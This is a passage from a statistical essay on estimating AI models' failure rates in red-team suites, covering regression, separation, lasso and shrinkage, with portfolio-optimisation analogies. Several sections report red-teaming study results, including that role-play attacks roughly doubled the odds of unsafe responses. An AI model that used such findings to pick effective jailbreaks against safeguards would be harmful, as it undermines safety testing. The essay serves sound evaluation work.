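Each attack method then multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor in every category. If testers never attacked a category with role-play, the regression can estimate the effect of role-play there from the other categories.

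In an unpenalised fit, the fitted probabilities in each category add up to the number of failures observed there. A category's fitted failure rate, averaged over the attempts actually made, therefore equals the direct estimate. The regression helps if the team wants the rate under a different mix of attack methods, such as equal use of all of them. To make the category rates less noisy, the regression must also shrink the category effects.

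### Counting the coefficients

If the 400 attempts in the running example used twelve attack methods and five languages, instead of the five methods and four languages counted earlier, the additive model would have 1 + 39 + 11 + 4 = 55 coefficients. A two-way interaction lets one factor's effect depend on another, as when role-play works better for fraud than for weapons. Including interactions for all three pairs of factors would add 39 × 11 + 39 × 4 + 11 × 4 = 629 coefficients.

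| Model | Coefficients | Ratio to 400 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Categories only | 40 | 0.10 |
| Category, method and language (main effects) | 55 | 0.14 |
| Main effects and category × method | 484 | 1.21 |
| Main effects and all two-way interactions | 684 | 1.71 |
| Every combination separate | 2,400 | 6 |

The estimation is harder than the ratios suggest. At least 80 of the 480 pairs of category and method have no attempts. The whole suite also produces only about 19 failures on average, so the data contain little information about what affects failure.

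It would be convenient if interactions were negligible, but results from *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) suggest otherwise. Without an attack, unsafe-response rates ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. Under attack, every hazard was between 14.78% and 22.66%. The odds of an unsafe response therefore rose at least elevenfold for violent crimes, about threefold for child sexual exploitation, and fell by a sixth for sexual content. An additive model would give all three the same multiplier. (The baseline percentages are all multiples of 1/192, so the lowest may represent just three unsafe responses. Even if the true rate were 4.5%, the top of the exact interval for 3 in 192, the odds would have more than tripled.)

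### Categories with no failures

If a category has ten attempts and no failures, lowering its coefficient always improves the fit, because the fitted probability moves closer to the observed 0%. The maximum-likelihood coefficient is therefore minus infinity. Software typically stops after some number of steps and reports a large negative coefficient with a very large standard error.

Statisticians call this separation. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) restates the classical condition that all the coefficients are finite only if the data overlap. The data overlap when every linear rule for telling failures from non-failures gets at least one attempt strictly right and at least one strictly wrong. A rule that predicts no failures in category 7 and makes no prediction for the other categories gets ten attempts right and none wrong,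 so one category with no observed failures is enough to break the condition.

About 29 categories in the running example have no failures. The regression fits a rate of 0% for each, which is no worse than the direct estimate. But each of these categories then has a coefficient of minus infinity, so its ten refusals fit perfectly whatever the method and language effects are. As a result, about 290 of the 400 attempts provide no information about which methods or languages lead to more failures.

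The overall ratio K/N does not show whether any category will have an infinite coefficient. For a 95% chance that all 36 safe categories have at least one failure each, the suite would need 325 attempts per category, which would make K/N 0.003. A single category with ten attempts and no failures would still have an infinite coefficient even if the other 39 had a million attempts each.

Either penalty keeps the estimated coefficient finite, because the penalty grows without limit as the coefficient moves towards minus infinity, while the improvement in fit is bounded.

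### The Candès–Sur threshold

For a different kind of feature, the ratio does predict whether the estimates exist. Candès and Sur work in the proportional regime, with p coefficients and N observations, and assume that the features follow a joint normal distribution. They prove that the maximum-likelihood estimate almost always exists when p/N is below a threshold and almost never when it is above. The threshold is

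min over t₀ and t₁ of E[(t₀Y + t₁V − Z)₊²]

Here Y is 1 for a failure and −1 otherwise, V is Y times a standard normal feature that carries all the real effect, Z is independent standard normal noise, and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. If the features have no effect on the outcome and a share q of attempts fail, this reduces to

min over t of q G(t) + (1 − q) G(−t), with G(t) = (1 + t²)Φ(t) + tφ(t)

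The threshold is 0.5 for q = 50% and 0.255 for a 90/10 split. In simulations with 4,000 observations and a 90/10 split, Candès and Sur found that the estimate existed in every run with a ratio below 0.24 and in none above 0.28. For the running example's 4.8%, the formula gives a threshold of 0.16, and real effects lower it further. The main-effects model has a ratio of 0.14, which is too close to the threshold to tell whether the estimate would exist, since the transition has a width of order 1/√N, or 0.05 here. The model with all two-way interactions would be far above the threshold.

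With category indicators, however, even the main-effects model is practically certain to have infinite coefficients. A normally distributed feature is nonzero on every attempt, so all 400 outcomes help determine its coefficient, whereas a category indicator is zero on 390 of them, which leaves only ten. Candès and Sur note that in their setting a rule that separates some observations and leaves the others exactly on the boundary has probability zero, but a clean category produces such a rule. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the threshold to other models for yes-or-no outcomes and to elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal but not sparse indicators.

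The threshold itself matters for regressions on dense features, such as numerical embeddings of the prompt text. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) points out that the known bias corrections for logistic estimates in the proportional regime work only on the side of the threshold where the estimate exists.

For a real log, checking directly for separation is better than relying on any threshold. With each outcome y coded as 1 or −1, a linear programme finds the coefficients b between −1 and 1 that maximise the sum of y × (b₀ + x·b), subject to every term being at least zero. Standard software solves this quickly. If the maximum is above zero, the data are separated. A table of failures by category, method and language is enough to spot the simplest cases.

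### What a lasso bound promises

With 684 coefficients and 400 attempts some penalty is unavoidable, and the lasso has an attractive guarantee. If only s of p coefficients are nonzero, then under suitable conditions the total squared error of the estimated coefficients is at most of order

s log p / N

*Error bounds for sparse classifiers in high-dimensions* (Dedieu, 2019) credits this rate for linear regression to Bickel and colleagues and proves a slightly better one, s log(p/s) / N, for logistic regression with an L1 penalty. Both rates grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidate coefficients, p. With ten nonzero coefficients, going from 55 candidates to 684 multiplies p/N by twelve but raises the linear-regression bound by only 63%.

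The conditions for Dedieu's bound on the distance between the estimated and true coefficients are hard to meet with red-team data. The main one, the restricted eigenvalue condition, requires roughly that any change concentrated on a few coefficients noticeably change the predictions. The bound is useless if some such change barely affects them. For logistic regression, the effect of changing one coefficient is measured by the average of x² p(1 − p), where x is the feature and p is the probability of failure. A standard normal feature with a 50% failure rate gives 0.25. An indicator for a category with a fortieth of the attempts and a 2% failure rate gives 0.025 × 0.0196, or about 0.0005. The bound is inversely proportional to this quantity, so, other things being equal, it is about 500 times looser for the indicator.

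Confounded designs violate the condition. If the testers used one attack method only on weapons requests, the column for that method and the column for its interaction with weapons are identical, and no penalty can separate their effects. Spreading every method over many categories avoids this and requires no extra attempts if the testers plan it in advance.

The theorem also assumes that the coefficients are sparse, and whether they are depends on how the categories are coded. If the baseline is one of the four dangerous categories, all 36 safe ones need nonzero coefficients. Giving every category its own penalised indicator, with no baseline, avoids this. The columns are then redundant, which would prevent an unpenalised fit from having a unique solution but is not a problem for the lasso.

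### Counting the selected coefficients

Dedieu's bound requires the analyst to assume that few coefficients matter. *The Lasso error is bounded iff its active set size is bounded* (Bellec, 2025) proves a result for the lasso in linear regression without this assumption. The result applies when the numbers of coefficients and observations grow in proportion, with at least as many coefficients as observations, normally distributed features, and a fixed penalty and noise level. Under these conditions, the error stays bounded exactly when the ratio of selected coefficients to observations does not approach 1.

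It is fairly intuitive that the lasso's error stays bounded when it selects well under N coefficients, because the data still constrain them and a huge error would show up as a bad fit. It is more surprising that a bounded error requires selecting well under N coefficients, since ridge regression keeps every coefficient and can still have a bounded error. The lasso differs because each selected feature must keep a fixed covariance, set by λ, with the residuals. Many selected features therefore require sizeable residuals. A fit with bounded error cannot meet this requirement if it selects almost N coefficients, because its residuals would be close to zero.

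Bellec suggests using the result to throw out penalties. For a red-team regression, that could work as follows:

1. Fit the lasso over a range of λ and count the nonzero coefficients each time.
2. Divide each count by the effective number of attempts, so that repeats of a prompt don't inflate the denominator.
3. Discard every λ whose ratio is close to 1. The theorem gives no exact cutoff.
4. Choose among the remaining values by cross-validation.

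A fit can pass this check and still be bad. The theorem bounds the error but doesn't guarantee that it is small, and it does not cover logistic regression or indicator features. The main-effects model always passes because its 55 coefficients can never be more than 14% of 400.

The check is even weaker when failures are rare. In the logistic version, the observed and fitted numbers of failures for each selected indicator differ by exactly λ. Each attempt belongs to at most six indicators (its category, method and language, and the three pairs), and the absolute gaps between outcomes and fitted probabilities add up to at most twice the number of failures. So the lasso can select at most 12 × failures / λ coefficients. With 19 failures and λ = 1.8, that limit is 126. This is only 32% of the attempts, but 19 failures are too few to estimate 126 coefficients reliably. Comparing the number of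 selected coefficients with the number of failures is therefore also sensible, although no theorem gives a limit for that ratio.

### Structured regression

A lasso on shared features has done well at a closely related task. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, wanted to know how well an AI system works for groups defined by several attributes at once, such as Hispanic women over 80. They start from the direct estimate for each group and fit a linear model to these estimates by minimising

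Σ (fitted value − direct estimate)² / (variance of the direct estimate) + λ Σ |coefficients|

In their main example, race, age and sex define 32 groups. The model has 42 indicators, one for each group and one for each value of an attribute, plus seven other features such as the average number of earlier hospital visits. With λ = 0 it returns the direct estimates, and with a very large λ it gives every group the same value. At values in between, a group's estimate can move towards those of groups that share its age or sex. Category, attack method and language could replace the three attributes.

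Herlihy and colleagues tested structured regression on a model that predicts hospital readmission, drawing samples of 5,000 admissions from about 74,000. A quarter of the groups had fewer than ten observations. Structured regression, a James–Stein estimator and empirical Bayes were about equally accurate, and all three were much more accurate than direct estimation, especially for small groups. Structured regression tended to be best in groups of at most 25, and empirical Bayes was slightly better in larger ones. They also constructed confidence intervals, which were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

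Fogliato and colleagues tested structured regression in experiments on language models. Its squared error averaged 0.68 times that of direct estimation when sample sizes followed the original datasets, and 0.73 times with twenty questions in every group. The standard deviations across datasets were 0.34 and 0.47, so structured regression would be less accurate than direct estimation on a dataset whose ratio was one standard deviation above the mean. Empirical Bayes was more accurate on almost all the datasets, but the researchers judged the two methods comparable overall and advised choosing whichever is easier to implement.

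For failure rates, the choice of variance estimate probably matters more than the choice between these methods. Fogliato and colleagues also used the plug-in variance for structured regression, which again leaves any category with no failures at 0%. Herlihy and colleagues avoided this problem by pooling the variance across groups and dividing it by each group's size. In their preliminary tests, pooling worked better, particularly on small datasets.

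Herlihy and colleagues also propose testing whether interactions are needed, by comparing the fit of a model with only the separate attributes to one that adds their combinations. In a small suite, this test can easily miss a real interaction. When their tests found no differences between groups in the false negative rate, they concluded that the samples were too small, not that the system treated the groups equally.

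### Mixed models fitted to red-team data

A mixed-effects model, the type Keller and colleagues used for benchmarks, is the L2 counterpart of these regressions. It can partially pool the effects of categories, methods, languages and each kind of interaction, with a separate variance for each. It replaces the 684 free coefficients with one common value and six variances. By that count the ratio of parameters to attempts is 7/400, or about 0.02, although the model still produces an estimate for every category and every pair. Several groups have fitted such models to large red-team datasets, usually partially pooling only some of the factors.

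Ford and colleagues presented 363 attack scenarios from three harm categories to four models, in English and Mexican Spanish, with and without an image. Nine native speakers per language rated every response, giving 52,272 ratings. Their regression had random effects for scenarios and raters, and ordinary coefficients for everything else. Role-play clearly had higher odds of success, about twice those of the reference method, which adds noise to the prompt. Telling the model to ignore its instructions had less than a third of the reference odds.

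None of the three harm categories clearly differed from the others. The estimated log-odds for illegal activities were 0.31 below those for disinformation, with a 95% interval from −0.82 to 0.15. It may seem odd that 52,272 ratings leave so much uncertainty. But scenarios differed enormously, with a standard deviation of 1.74 on the log-odds scale, and there were only 68 for disinformation and 167 for illegal activities. Scenario differences alone give the contrast a standard error of

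√(1.74²/68 + 1.74²/167) = 0.25

and therefore an interval of plus or minus 0.49, almost exactly the width reported. More raters or more models would hardly have narrowed it. The study would have needed more scenarios.

The effect of language varied by attack method and by model, which a regression with only an additive language effect would have missed. In Spanish, role-play lost more than half of its advantage over added noise, while harmful images became relatively more effective. Pixtral Large failed much less often in Spanish (32% against 51%), while Qwen Omni failed slightly more often (36% against 31%). A different panel rated each language, so some of the overall gap may come from the raters, but a more lenient panel would shift both models' rates in the same direction.

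Earlier work with the same scenarios also found that the prompt matters far more than the rater. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, reported standard deviations of 1.92 for prompts and 0.66 for participants. They listed role-play, refusal suppression and strategic framing as effective. The later study confirmed only role-play, though its intervals are too wide to rule out the other two. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, combined 82,256 ratings of eight models and again found much more variance between prompts (2.32) than between participants (0.36). They caution that the fitting procedure had not fully converged, even with that many ratings. A team with only 400 attempts may also have trouble fitting a model with six variances.

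Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, estimated how much results vary between harm categories. They rewrote five real sets of red-team instructions to target three harm categories at three levels of detail, had a language model generate attacks from each version, and ran the attacks against five open models. They then fitted a mixed model to the 20,812 valid results. On the log-odds scale, the variance was 0.046 between harm categories, 0.074 between target models and 0.021 between instruction templates.

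At their average success rate of about 17%, a variance of 0.046 corresponds to a standard deviation of three percentage points between categories, or A = 0.0009. With ten attempts per category, the shrinkage formula would give each direct estimate a weight of only 6%, compared with 65% in the running example, so each category's final estimate would come almost entirely from the common rate.

Three categories are too few to estimate a variance well, and the model allowed them to differ only by a constant amount. Feffer and colleagues found that more specific instructions made attacks less successful for physical harm and harm to people's autonomy, but that the most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm. The MLCommons hazards also differed far more without an attack than with one. A between-category variance from another team's suite is therefore a poor substitute for one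 that a team estimates from its own attempts, under the attacks it used.

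## When an L1 penalty has no effect or takes effect too late

In the portfolio problem that Kondor and colleagues studied, an L1 penalty took effect only when the error was so large that they considered the optimisation pointless. If this finding carried over to failure rates, L1 penalties would be of little use to red teams. Whether it carries over depends on why the penalty fails for portfolios.

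### Choosing weights from an estimated covariance matrix

An investor divides a budget among K assets and wants the mix whose return varies least. A negative weight stands for a short position, in which the investor sells a borrowed asset and gains if its price falls. If C_ij is the covariance of assets i and j, the penalised problem is to minimise

Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j C_ij + λ Σ_i |w_i|, subject to w_1 + … + w_K = 1

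The investor has to estimate C from T past periods, so the ratio that matters is r = K/T.

In this example, the asset returns are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The best weights are then proportional to 1/σ_i², where σ_i² is the variance of asset i, so every asset has a positive weight. The investor doesn't know any of this and has to estimate 820 variances and covariances for forty assets.

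Their penalty could also treat positive and negative weights differently. In the extreme case, it penalizes negative weights infinitely and positive ones not at all, which bans short positions. Kondor, Papp and Caccioli (2017) had already solved that case in *Analytic solution to variance optimization with no short-selling*.

Both papers measure the relative error by comparing the chosen mix with the best possible one, using the true covariances for both:

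relative error = √(variance of the chosen mix / lowest possible variance) − 1

A relative error of 29% means that the return of the chosen mix has a standard deviation 29% higher than necessary.

### Why the penalty does nothing at first

Brodie, Daubechies and colleagues (2007), in *Sparse and stable Markowitz portfolios*, pointed out a consequence of the fixed budget. Because the weights sum to 1,

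Σ |w_i| = 1 + 2 × (total size of the negative weights)

The L1 penalty therefore penalises only short positions. If the unpenalised solution has no negative weights, the penalty cannot change it, however large λ is. As λ grows, the solution approaches the one under a ban on short positions, so an L1 penalty can do no more than that ban.

Negative weights become more common as r increases. Without a penalty, the estimated weights scatter around the true ones. When all the assets have the same variance, the formulas in the 2017 paper give the estimates a standard deviation of √(r / (1 − r)) times the average weight. At r = 0.1 the standard deviation is a third of the average weight, so an estimate has to be three standard deviations too low to fall below zero, which happens to about one weight in 700. With forty assets, the penalty would leave the solution unchanged in roughly nineteen datasets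 out of twenty. At r = 0.5 the standard deviation equals the average weight, and 16% of the weights are negative.

Kondor and colleagues attribute the poor performance to the L1 penalty growing linearly with the weights while the variance grows quadratically. That can't be the whole explanation, because banning negative weights is equivalent to putting an infinite penalty on them, and it is just as ineffective at r = 0.1.

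### The replica method and its support

The formulas for the penalised problem come from the replica method, which physicists developed for disordered materials. It treats every possible set of weights as a state of an imaginary physical system whose energy is the penalised variance. As the temperature falls, the system settles into its lowest-energy state, which is the solution the investor wants. The properties of that state follow from the logarithm of Z, a sum of contributions from all the states.

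Z depends on the dataset, so describing the typical solution requires averaging log Z over all possible datasets, which is very hard. Averaging Z^n for a whole number n is much easier, because Z^n describes n copies, or replicas, of the system that share the same data. The method is to derive a formula for whole numbers, assume that it also holds between them, and let n shrink to zero, so that (Z^n − 1)/n approaches log Z.

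The step from whole numbers to values near zero is unproven here, and in general more than one formula could fit the whole numbers. Kondor and colleagues argue that the simplest formula should work because the objective is convex, so all the replicas should end up at the same minimum, but they still call the results heuristic. The results also describe the proportional regime, where K and T are both very large.

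They therefore checked the formulas by simulation. With 100 assets and 300 periods, the number of weights set to zero rose in steps as the penalty grew, and the steps roughly followed the theoretical curve even in a single dataset. Averaging over ten datasets removed most of the fluctuation. The error formula agreed well with simulations even with only 50 assets.

The replica result has firmer support in the unpenalised case. Minimising a variance under a budget constraint is equivalent to a linear regression with K − 1 coefficients. For normal data, standard regression theory then gives the expected variance of the chosen mix as 1 + (K − 1)/(T − K) times the lowest possible variance. For large K and T, this factor approaches 1/(1 − r), the replica result.

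The investor will not see this error in the data used for the fit. El Karoui (2010), in *High-dimensionality effects in the Markowitz problem and other quadratic programs*, proved that for normal data the minimised sample variance is about 1 − r times the lowest possible variance. At r = 0.4, the chosen mix appears to have 0.6 times the lowest possible variance, but its true variance is 1.67 times the lowest possible. El Karoui also found that the underestimate is worse for a family of distributions with heavier tails.

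### The error at different ratios

When all assets have the same variance, the relative error is √q − 1, with

- no penalty: q = 1 / (1 − r)
- ban on negative weights: q = 1 / [r Ψ(x)²], where x solves W(x) = 1/(2r)

Here Ψ(x) = xΦ(x) + φ(x) and W(x) = [(x² + 1)Φ(x) + xφ(x)] / 2, where φ and Φ are again the standard normal density and distribution function. The ban sets a share Φ(−x) of the weights to zero.

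| Ratio r = K/T | Error, no penalty | Error, ban on negative weights | Negative weights, no penalty | Zero weights under the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 11.8% | 11.3% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 17% | 6% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 29% | 22% | 11% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 27% | 16% | 15% |
| 1 | infinite | 48% | – | 32% |
| 2 | no solution | 77% (limit) | – | 50% (limit) |

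Kondor and colleagues plotted lines of equal error for ordinary L1 penalties, which treat positive and negative weights equally, with penalty strength on one axis and r on the other. Below about r = 0.3 the lines are almost flat, so the error hardly depends on the penalty. The first line that visibly rises is for a 40% error. A very weak penalty also helps little near r = 1, where the unpenalised error becomes infinite. It keeps the error finite, but the error still peaks sharply there before falling at higher r.

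Whether the effect comes too late depends on how much error is tolerable. With forty assets, keeping the error down to 10% takes about 230 periods without a penalty and 224 with the ban. For a 20% error the numbers are 131 and 112, and for 40% they are 82 and 50. An investor who could accept a 40% error would therefore need over a third less data with the ban. But few people would accept an error that large, and those who need a small error gain almost nothing.

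Results on actual stock returns look better. Brodie and colleagues built L1-penalised portfolios from two standard sets of US data covering 1973 to 2006, and these consistently gave a better return for their risk than equal weighting. This is consistent with the theory, because equal weights are the best possible in the model with equal variances but can be far from the best for real returns, which are strongly correlated. A portfolio can also beat equal weighting and still be far from the best possible one.

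### Why the solution breaks down at r = 2

The sample variance of a mix is the average of its squared returns over the T periods. It is zero only if the mix returned zero in every period, so its K weights must satisfy T linear equations. When K is greater than T, these equations always have solutions, and apart from rare coincidences one of them can be scaled to satisfy the budget. Many mixes then look riskless, and we cannot use the data to choose between them. The unpenalised problem therefore breaks down at r = 1, whatever the distribution of returns.

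Under the ban, a mix that looks riskless must also have no negative weights. With two assets and one period, the two returns must have opposite signs so that positive amounts of each can cancel. If returns are symmetric around zero, that happens half the time.

The general case uses the same symmetry. Reversing the sign of one asset's returns produces an equally probable dataset, so every pattern of positive and negative weights has the same chance of containing a solution. Counting the patterns that the solutions pass through gives the probability that some mix without short positions looks riskless:

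probability = [C(K − 1, T) + C(K − 1, T + 1) + … + C(K − 1, K − 1)] / 2^(K − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is also the probability of getting at least T heads in K − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The expected number of heads is about K/2, so the probability passes one half when T falls to K/2, which is r = 2. For K = 40 it is 0.05% with thirty periods, 50% with twenty and 99.95% with ten. As K grows, the change becomes a sudden jump at r = 2. It depends on the symmetry of the returns and not on their being normal.

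The two breakdowns look different. Near r = 1, unpenalised weights become enormous, with large positive and negative positions that nearly cancel. The ban prevents this, so the relative error at r = 2 is only 77%, but a tiny change in the data can then produce a completely different mix. Kondor and colleagues note that this second instability is much easier to overlook.

Papp, Kondor and Caccioli (2021) explain in *Optimizing Expected Shortfall under an ℓ1 constraint* that the limit of one half on the share of zero weights depends on the assets being independent, and that mostly positive correlations allow more zeros. Kercheval and Sowunmi (2026), in *The Long-Only Minimum Variance Portfolio in a One-Factor Market*, give an extreme case in which all assets respond, to different degrees, to one common factor. In their example with 5,000 assets, the lowest-variance portfolio without short positions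 uses only 319. The example uses the true covariances, so the zeros are not caused by a lack of data.

### Solvers that hide the breakdown

In a simulation in the 2017 paper, Kondor and colleagues solved the unpenalised problem for 100 assets with fmincon, a standard optimisation routine in Matlab, and averaged over 1,000 datasets. The error rose steeply as r approached 1, as the theory predicts. Above 1, where no unique solution exists, the error fell again and the program returned stable answers, which at first seemed to contradict the theory.

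The routine effectively includes a weak L2 penalty. This has no noticeable effect as long as the data determine the solution. When many mixes have a sample variance of zero, the penalty makes the routine choose the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is the one closest to equal weighting. The simulated assets all had the same variance, so equal weighting was the true optimum, and the error fell as the answers approached it. Some routines behaved the same way beyond r = 2 under the ban.

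A user could easily mistake such an answer for something learned from the data. Without a ban, comparing K with T before running the solver is enough to catch the problem. With a ban, the user should also check whether the minimised sample variance is zero up to rounding, because if it is, a unique answer would come from the solver's defaults.

### The contrast with an L2 penalty

Papp, Caccioli and Kondor obtained a more favourable result for an L2 penalty in *Bias-variance trade-off in portfolio optimization under Expected Shortfall with ℓ2 regularization* (2016), which uses a different measure of risk, expected shortfall. This is the average loss in the worst cases, which bank regulators define as the worst 2.5%. Most of the data carry little information about these cases, so estimating it takes many more observations. For 100 assets, limiting the error to 5% takes more than 7,200 periods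 without a penalty, compared with about 1,080 when the investor minimises the variance.

With a strong enough L2 penalty, the same error is possible at a ratio up to about four times as high, which would cut the 7,200 periods to roughly 1,800. That is a large reduction, but the ratio is still only 0.06. At higher ratios the penalty can still keep the error small, but the answer then comes almost entirely from the penalty. Papp and colleagues found only a narrow range in which the data and the penalty both matter.

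For the same measure of risk, the 2021 paper found that an L1 penalty begins to make a difference at about r = 0.1, when the error is already about 20%. According to the paper, if the penalty sets a share n0 of the weights to zero, the problem behaves like an unpenalised one with the ratio (1 − n0) r. Under the model's assumptions n0 is at most one half, so the ratio at which the optimisation breaks down can at most double.

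The comparison favours L2 because an L2 penalty pulls the weights towards equality, and equal weights are the true optimum in the 2016 model, where all assets have the same distribution. An infinitely strong L2 penalty would therefore give no error. The L1 penalty is the same for all mixes without short positions, so it does not favour equal weights, and it sets some weights to zero that should not be zero. Much of the difference between the two results therefore comes from how well each penalty suits this particular model.

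### Which assumptions hold for failure rates

Estimating a separate failure rate for each category differs from the portfolio problem in all the respects that matter here.

One difference from the portfolio problem is the budget. Departures from the common rate do not have to add up to a fixed total, so an L1 penalty on them is never constant. At ten attempts per category (K/N = 0.1), a small penalty reduced the average squared error in the running example by about a third. At the same ratio in the portfolio problem, even the ban has practically no effect. An L1 penalty would also be useless for failure data if a team instead estimated each category's share of all failures. The shares cannot be negative and must sum to 1, so their absolute values also sum to 1, and the penalty has no effect with any amount of data.

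Another is coupling. The variance of a mix contains products of weights, so an error in one covariance affects many weights at once, and the solution requires the inverse of a K × K matrix. Direct estimates of failure rates have no such links. (Shrinkage and the L1 fit do link the categories, but only through a few shared numbers such as the common rate, which all the attempts help to estimate.)

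In the portfolio problem, the excess variance is r / (1 − r) times the lowest possible variance, so it becomes infinite at r = 1. In the running example, the average squared error of the direct estimates is 0.0386 × K/N, which grows linearly through ratios of 0.3 and 1. The value 0.3 comes from how often estimated portfolio weights turn negative, so it is not a threshold for failure rates.

The remaining difference is sparsity. Kondor and colleagues deliberately assumed no sparsity or other prior knowledge, and in their model no true weight is zero. An L1 penalty on departures makes sense for a suite in which most categories share a rate, as 36 of the 40 do in the running example. The portfolio result does not show how well a penalty works when the true values are sparse.

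Regressions on category, attack method and language fall between the two problems. Their coefficients are coupled, so the ratio of coefficients to attempts matters, but they have no budget constraint. The thresholds of Candès and Sur and the condition of Bellec are more relevant to these regressions than 0.3, within the limits already described.

### Weights for combining category scores

A red team might want to combine the forty failure rates into one index that varies as little as possible between repeated runs of the suite, so that a change after a model update stands out. This task does have the form of the portfolio problem. Suppose the team runs the base suite of 400 attempts T times on the same model.

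The table compares this task with estimating the forty failure rates from the same attempts. The typical error of a rate is the square root of the average sampling variance. The last two columns give the excess standard deviation of the index, calculated from the portfolio formulas with the running example's unequal variances.

| Runs, T | Attempts per category | K/N | Typical error of a failure rate | K/T | Excess, no penalty | Excess, ban on negative weights |
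|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4,000 | 0.00025 | 0.3 points | 0.1 | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.6 points | 0.4 | 29% | 22% |
| 40 | 400 | 0.0025 | 1.0 point | 1 | infinite | 48% |

With forty runs, the team knows the failure rates to within about one percentage point but still cannot choose the weights without a penalty or a ban. The problem is slightly worse than the table shows, because the portfolio model assumes the average returns are known, whereas the team has to subtract each category's average rate from its results. This uses up one observation, so with forty runs the covariance matrix has no inverse.

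Equal weights, which require no estimation, would give an excess of 34% in this example. The ban does better than that with a hundred runs but clearly worse with forty. The L1 penalty therefore comes too late here, because at the ratio where it keeps the calculation from failing, a simple average is better.

If the team has good reason to believe that the categories vary independently between runs, it can do much better by estimating only forty variances and weighting each category by the inverse of its variance. With a hundred runs, the excess would be only a few per cent. But all the categories may move together, for example if the judge is stricter on some days than others. Kercheval and Sowunmi's result suggests that banning negative weights could then discard most of the suite.

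The index also gives too little weight to the dangerous categories, and more runs will not fix this. In the running example, a category with a 30% failure rate varies much more between runs than one with a 2% rate, so the best weights give the four dangerous categories together only 1% of the total. The index would average 2.3%, less than half the mean failure rate. The ban makes this worse because, as Kondor and colleagues showed, it removes the most variable assets most often. With a hundred runs, their formula implies that it would drop a given dangerous category 34% of the time and a given safe one 10% of the time. The index might help to detect a change in the model, but it would be a very misleading safety score.

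Small runs cause another problem. If each run made only one attempt per category, about five of the safe categories would show no failures in a hundred runs. Their sample variance would be zero, so the optimisation would put all the weight on them, with or without the ban. The ratio K/T would still be 0.4, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

L2 methods are more promising for a team that needs such an index and has few runs. In *Two is better than one*, Bodnar, Parolya and Thorsén (2022) add an L2 penalty when choosing the weights, then move the result part of the way towards fixed target weights. They derive the strength of both steps from the data. Their method allows any fixed ratio of variables to observations, including ratios above 1, and does not assume normal returns. It gave a lower variance than earlier methods in most of their simulations and tests on stock data. The target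 is often equal weights, but it can be any weights chosen in advance, so a safety team could give more weight to the harms it considers most serious.

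## How few attempts per category are too few

Direct estimates of failure rates have no threshold like the one at K/T = 1 for covariance matrices, but shrinkage breaks down when each category has only one attempt. The right amount of shrinkage depends on how much the true rates differ between categories, and single attempts contain no information about that. Two or three attempts per category make it possible in principle to estimate the differences, but forty categories usually produce too few failures for a useful estimate.

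### One attempt per category

Three suites with the same mean failure rate of 4.8% can have different rates in each category. In the uniform suite, every category fails 4.8% of the time. In the running example, each category fails either 2% or 30% of the time. In the all-or-nothing suite, 4.8% of the categories always fail and the rest never do. A single attempt on a random category fails with probability 4.8% in all three suites, so one attempt per category cannot distinguish them, even with a million categories.

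Yet the best estimate for a category depends heavily on which suite it belongs to. After a failure, that estimate is the average of p² divided by the average of p.

| Suite | Best estimate after a failure | Best estimate after no failure |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Running example | 19.5% | 4.1% |
| All-or-nothing | 100% | 0% |

The moment formula for A becomes 0/0 when n = 1. The denominator, 1 − 1/n, is zero, and the numerator is zero whatever the data, because outcomes that are all 0 or 1 always have a variance of m(1 − m), where m is their mean.

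Maximum likelihood also cannot estimate the strength of the shrinkage from one attempt per category. If X of the K attempts fail, the beta-binomial likelihood is m^X (1 − m)^(K − X), where m = α / (α + β). The strength depends on α + β, which for a given m can take any value without changing the likelihood. *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method* (Nguyen, Pal and Dang, 2026) gives the simplest case, with one attempt and a beta prior that is symmetric around 50%. Both outcomes then have probability 1/2 however strong the prior is.

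Nguyen and colleagues also show that α and β cannot be learned from a single category, however many attempts it has. No finite α and β maximise the likelihood, and as the likelihood approaches its upper limit, the estimate approaches the direct estimate. Their argument covers only the single-category case, although they question whether empirical Bayes works at all. Learning α + β takes several categories, with at least two attempts in some of them.

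With one attempt per category, the strength of shrinkage therefore has to come from outside the data, for example from earlier tests of the same categories under the same attacks. A category that failed its only attempt gets an estimate of 19.5% with the running example's A of 0.00706, but only 6.7% with A = 0.0009, the value implied by the red-team data of Feffer and colleagues.

Reporting the overall rate for every category is a reasonable fallback for a team without good outside information. Its average squared error in the running example is 0.0080, compared with 0.0386 for the direct estimates. Even shrinkage with exactly the right A would lower the error only to 0.0069.

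### What each further attempt adds

The probability of x failures in n attempts is a polynomial of degree n in the failure rate p. Its average over the categories therefore depends only on the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ, which are the first n moments of the distribution of rates. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) uses this to show that n attempts per category give no information about any higher moment. It also gives an unbiased estimate of each of the first n moments. For the average of p², this estimate is the share of failing pairs that appears in the moment formula for A.

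Two attempts per category thus identify the mean and A, but not the shape of the distribution. Suppose that about a quarter of the categories had a failure rate of 19.5% and the others never failed. This suite would have the same mean and A as the running example, so two attempts per category could not distinguish the two suites. Yet the best estimate for a category that failed both attempts would be 19.5% in this suite and 29% in the running example.

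In general, the best estimate after n failures in n attempts is the average of pⁿ⁺¹ divided by the average of pⁿ, which requires one more moment than the data identify. Linear shrinkage needs only the mean and A, so two attempts per category, with enough categories, are sufficient to find the best linear rule from the data alone. Any more refined rule, such as the two-group prior, also relies on an assumption about the shape of the distribution of failure rates.

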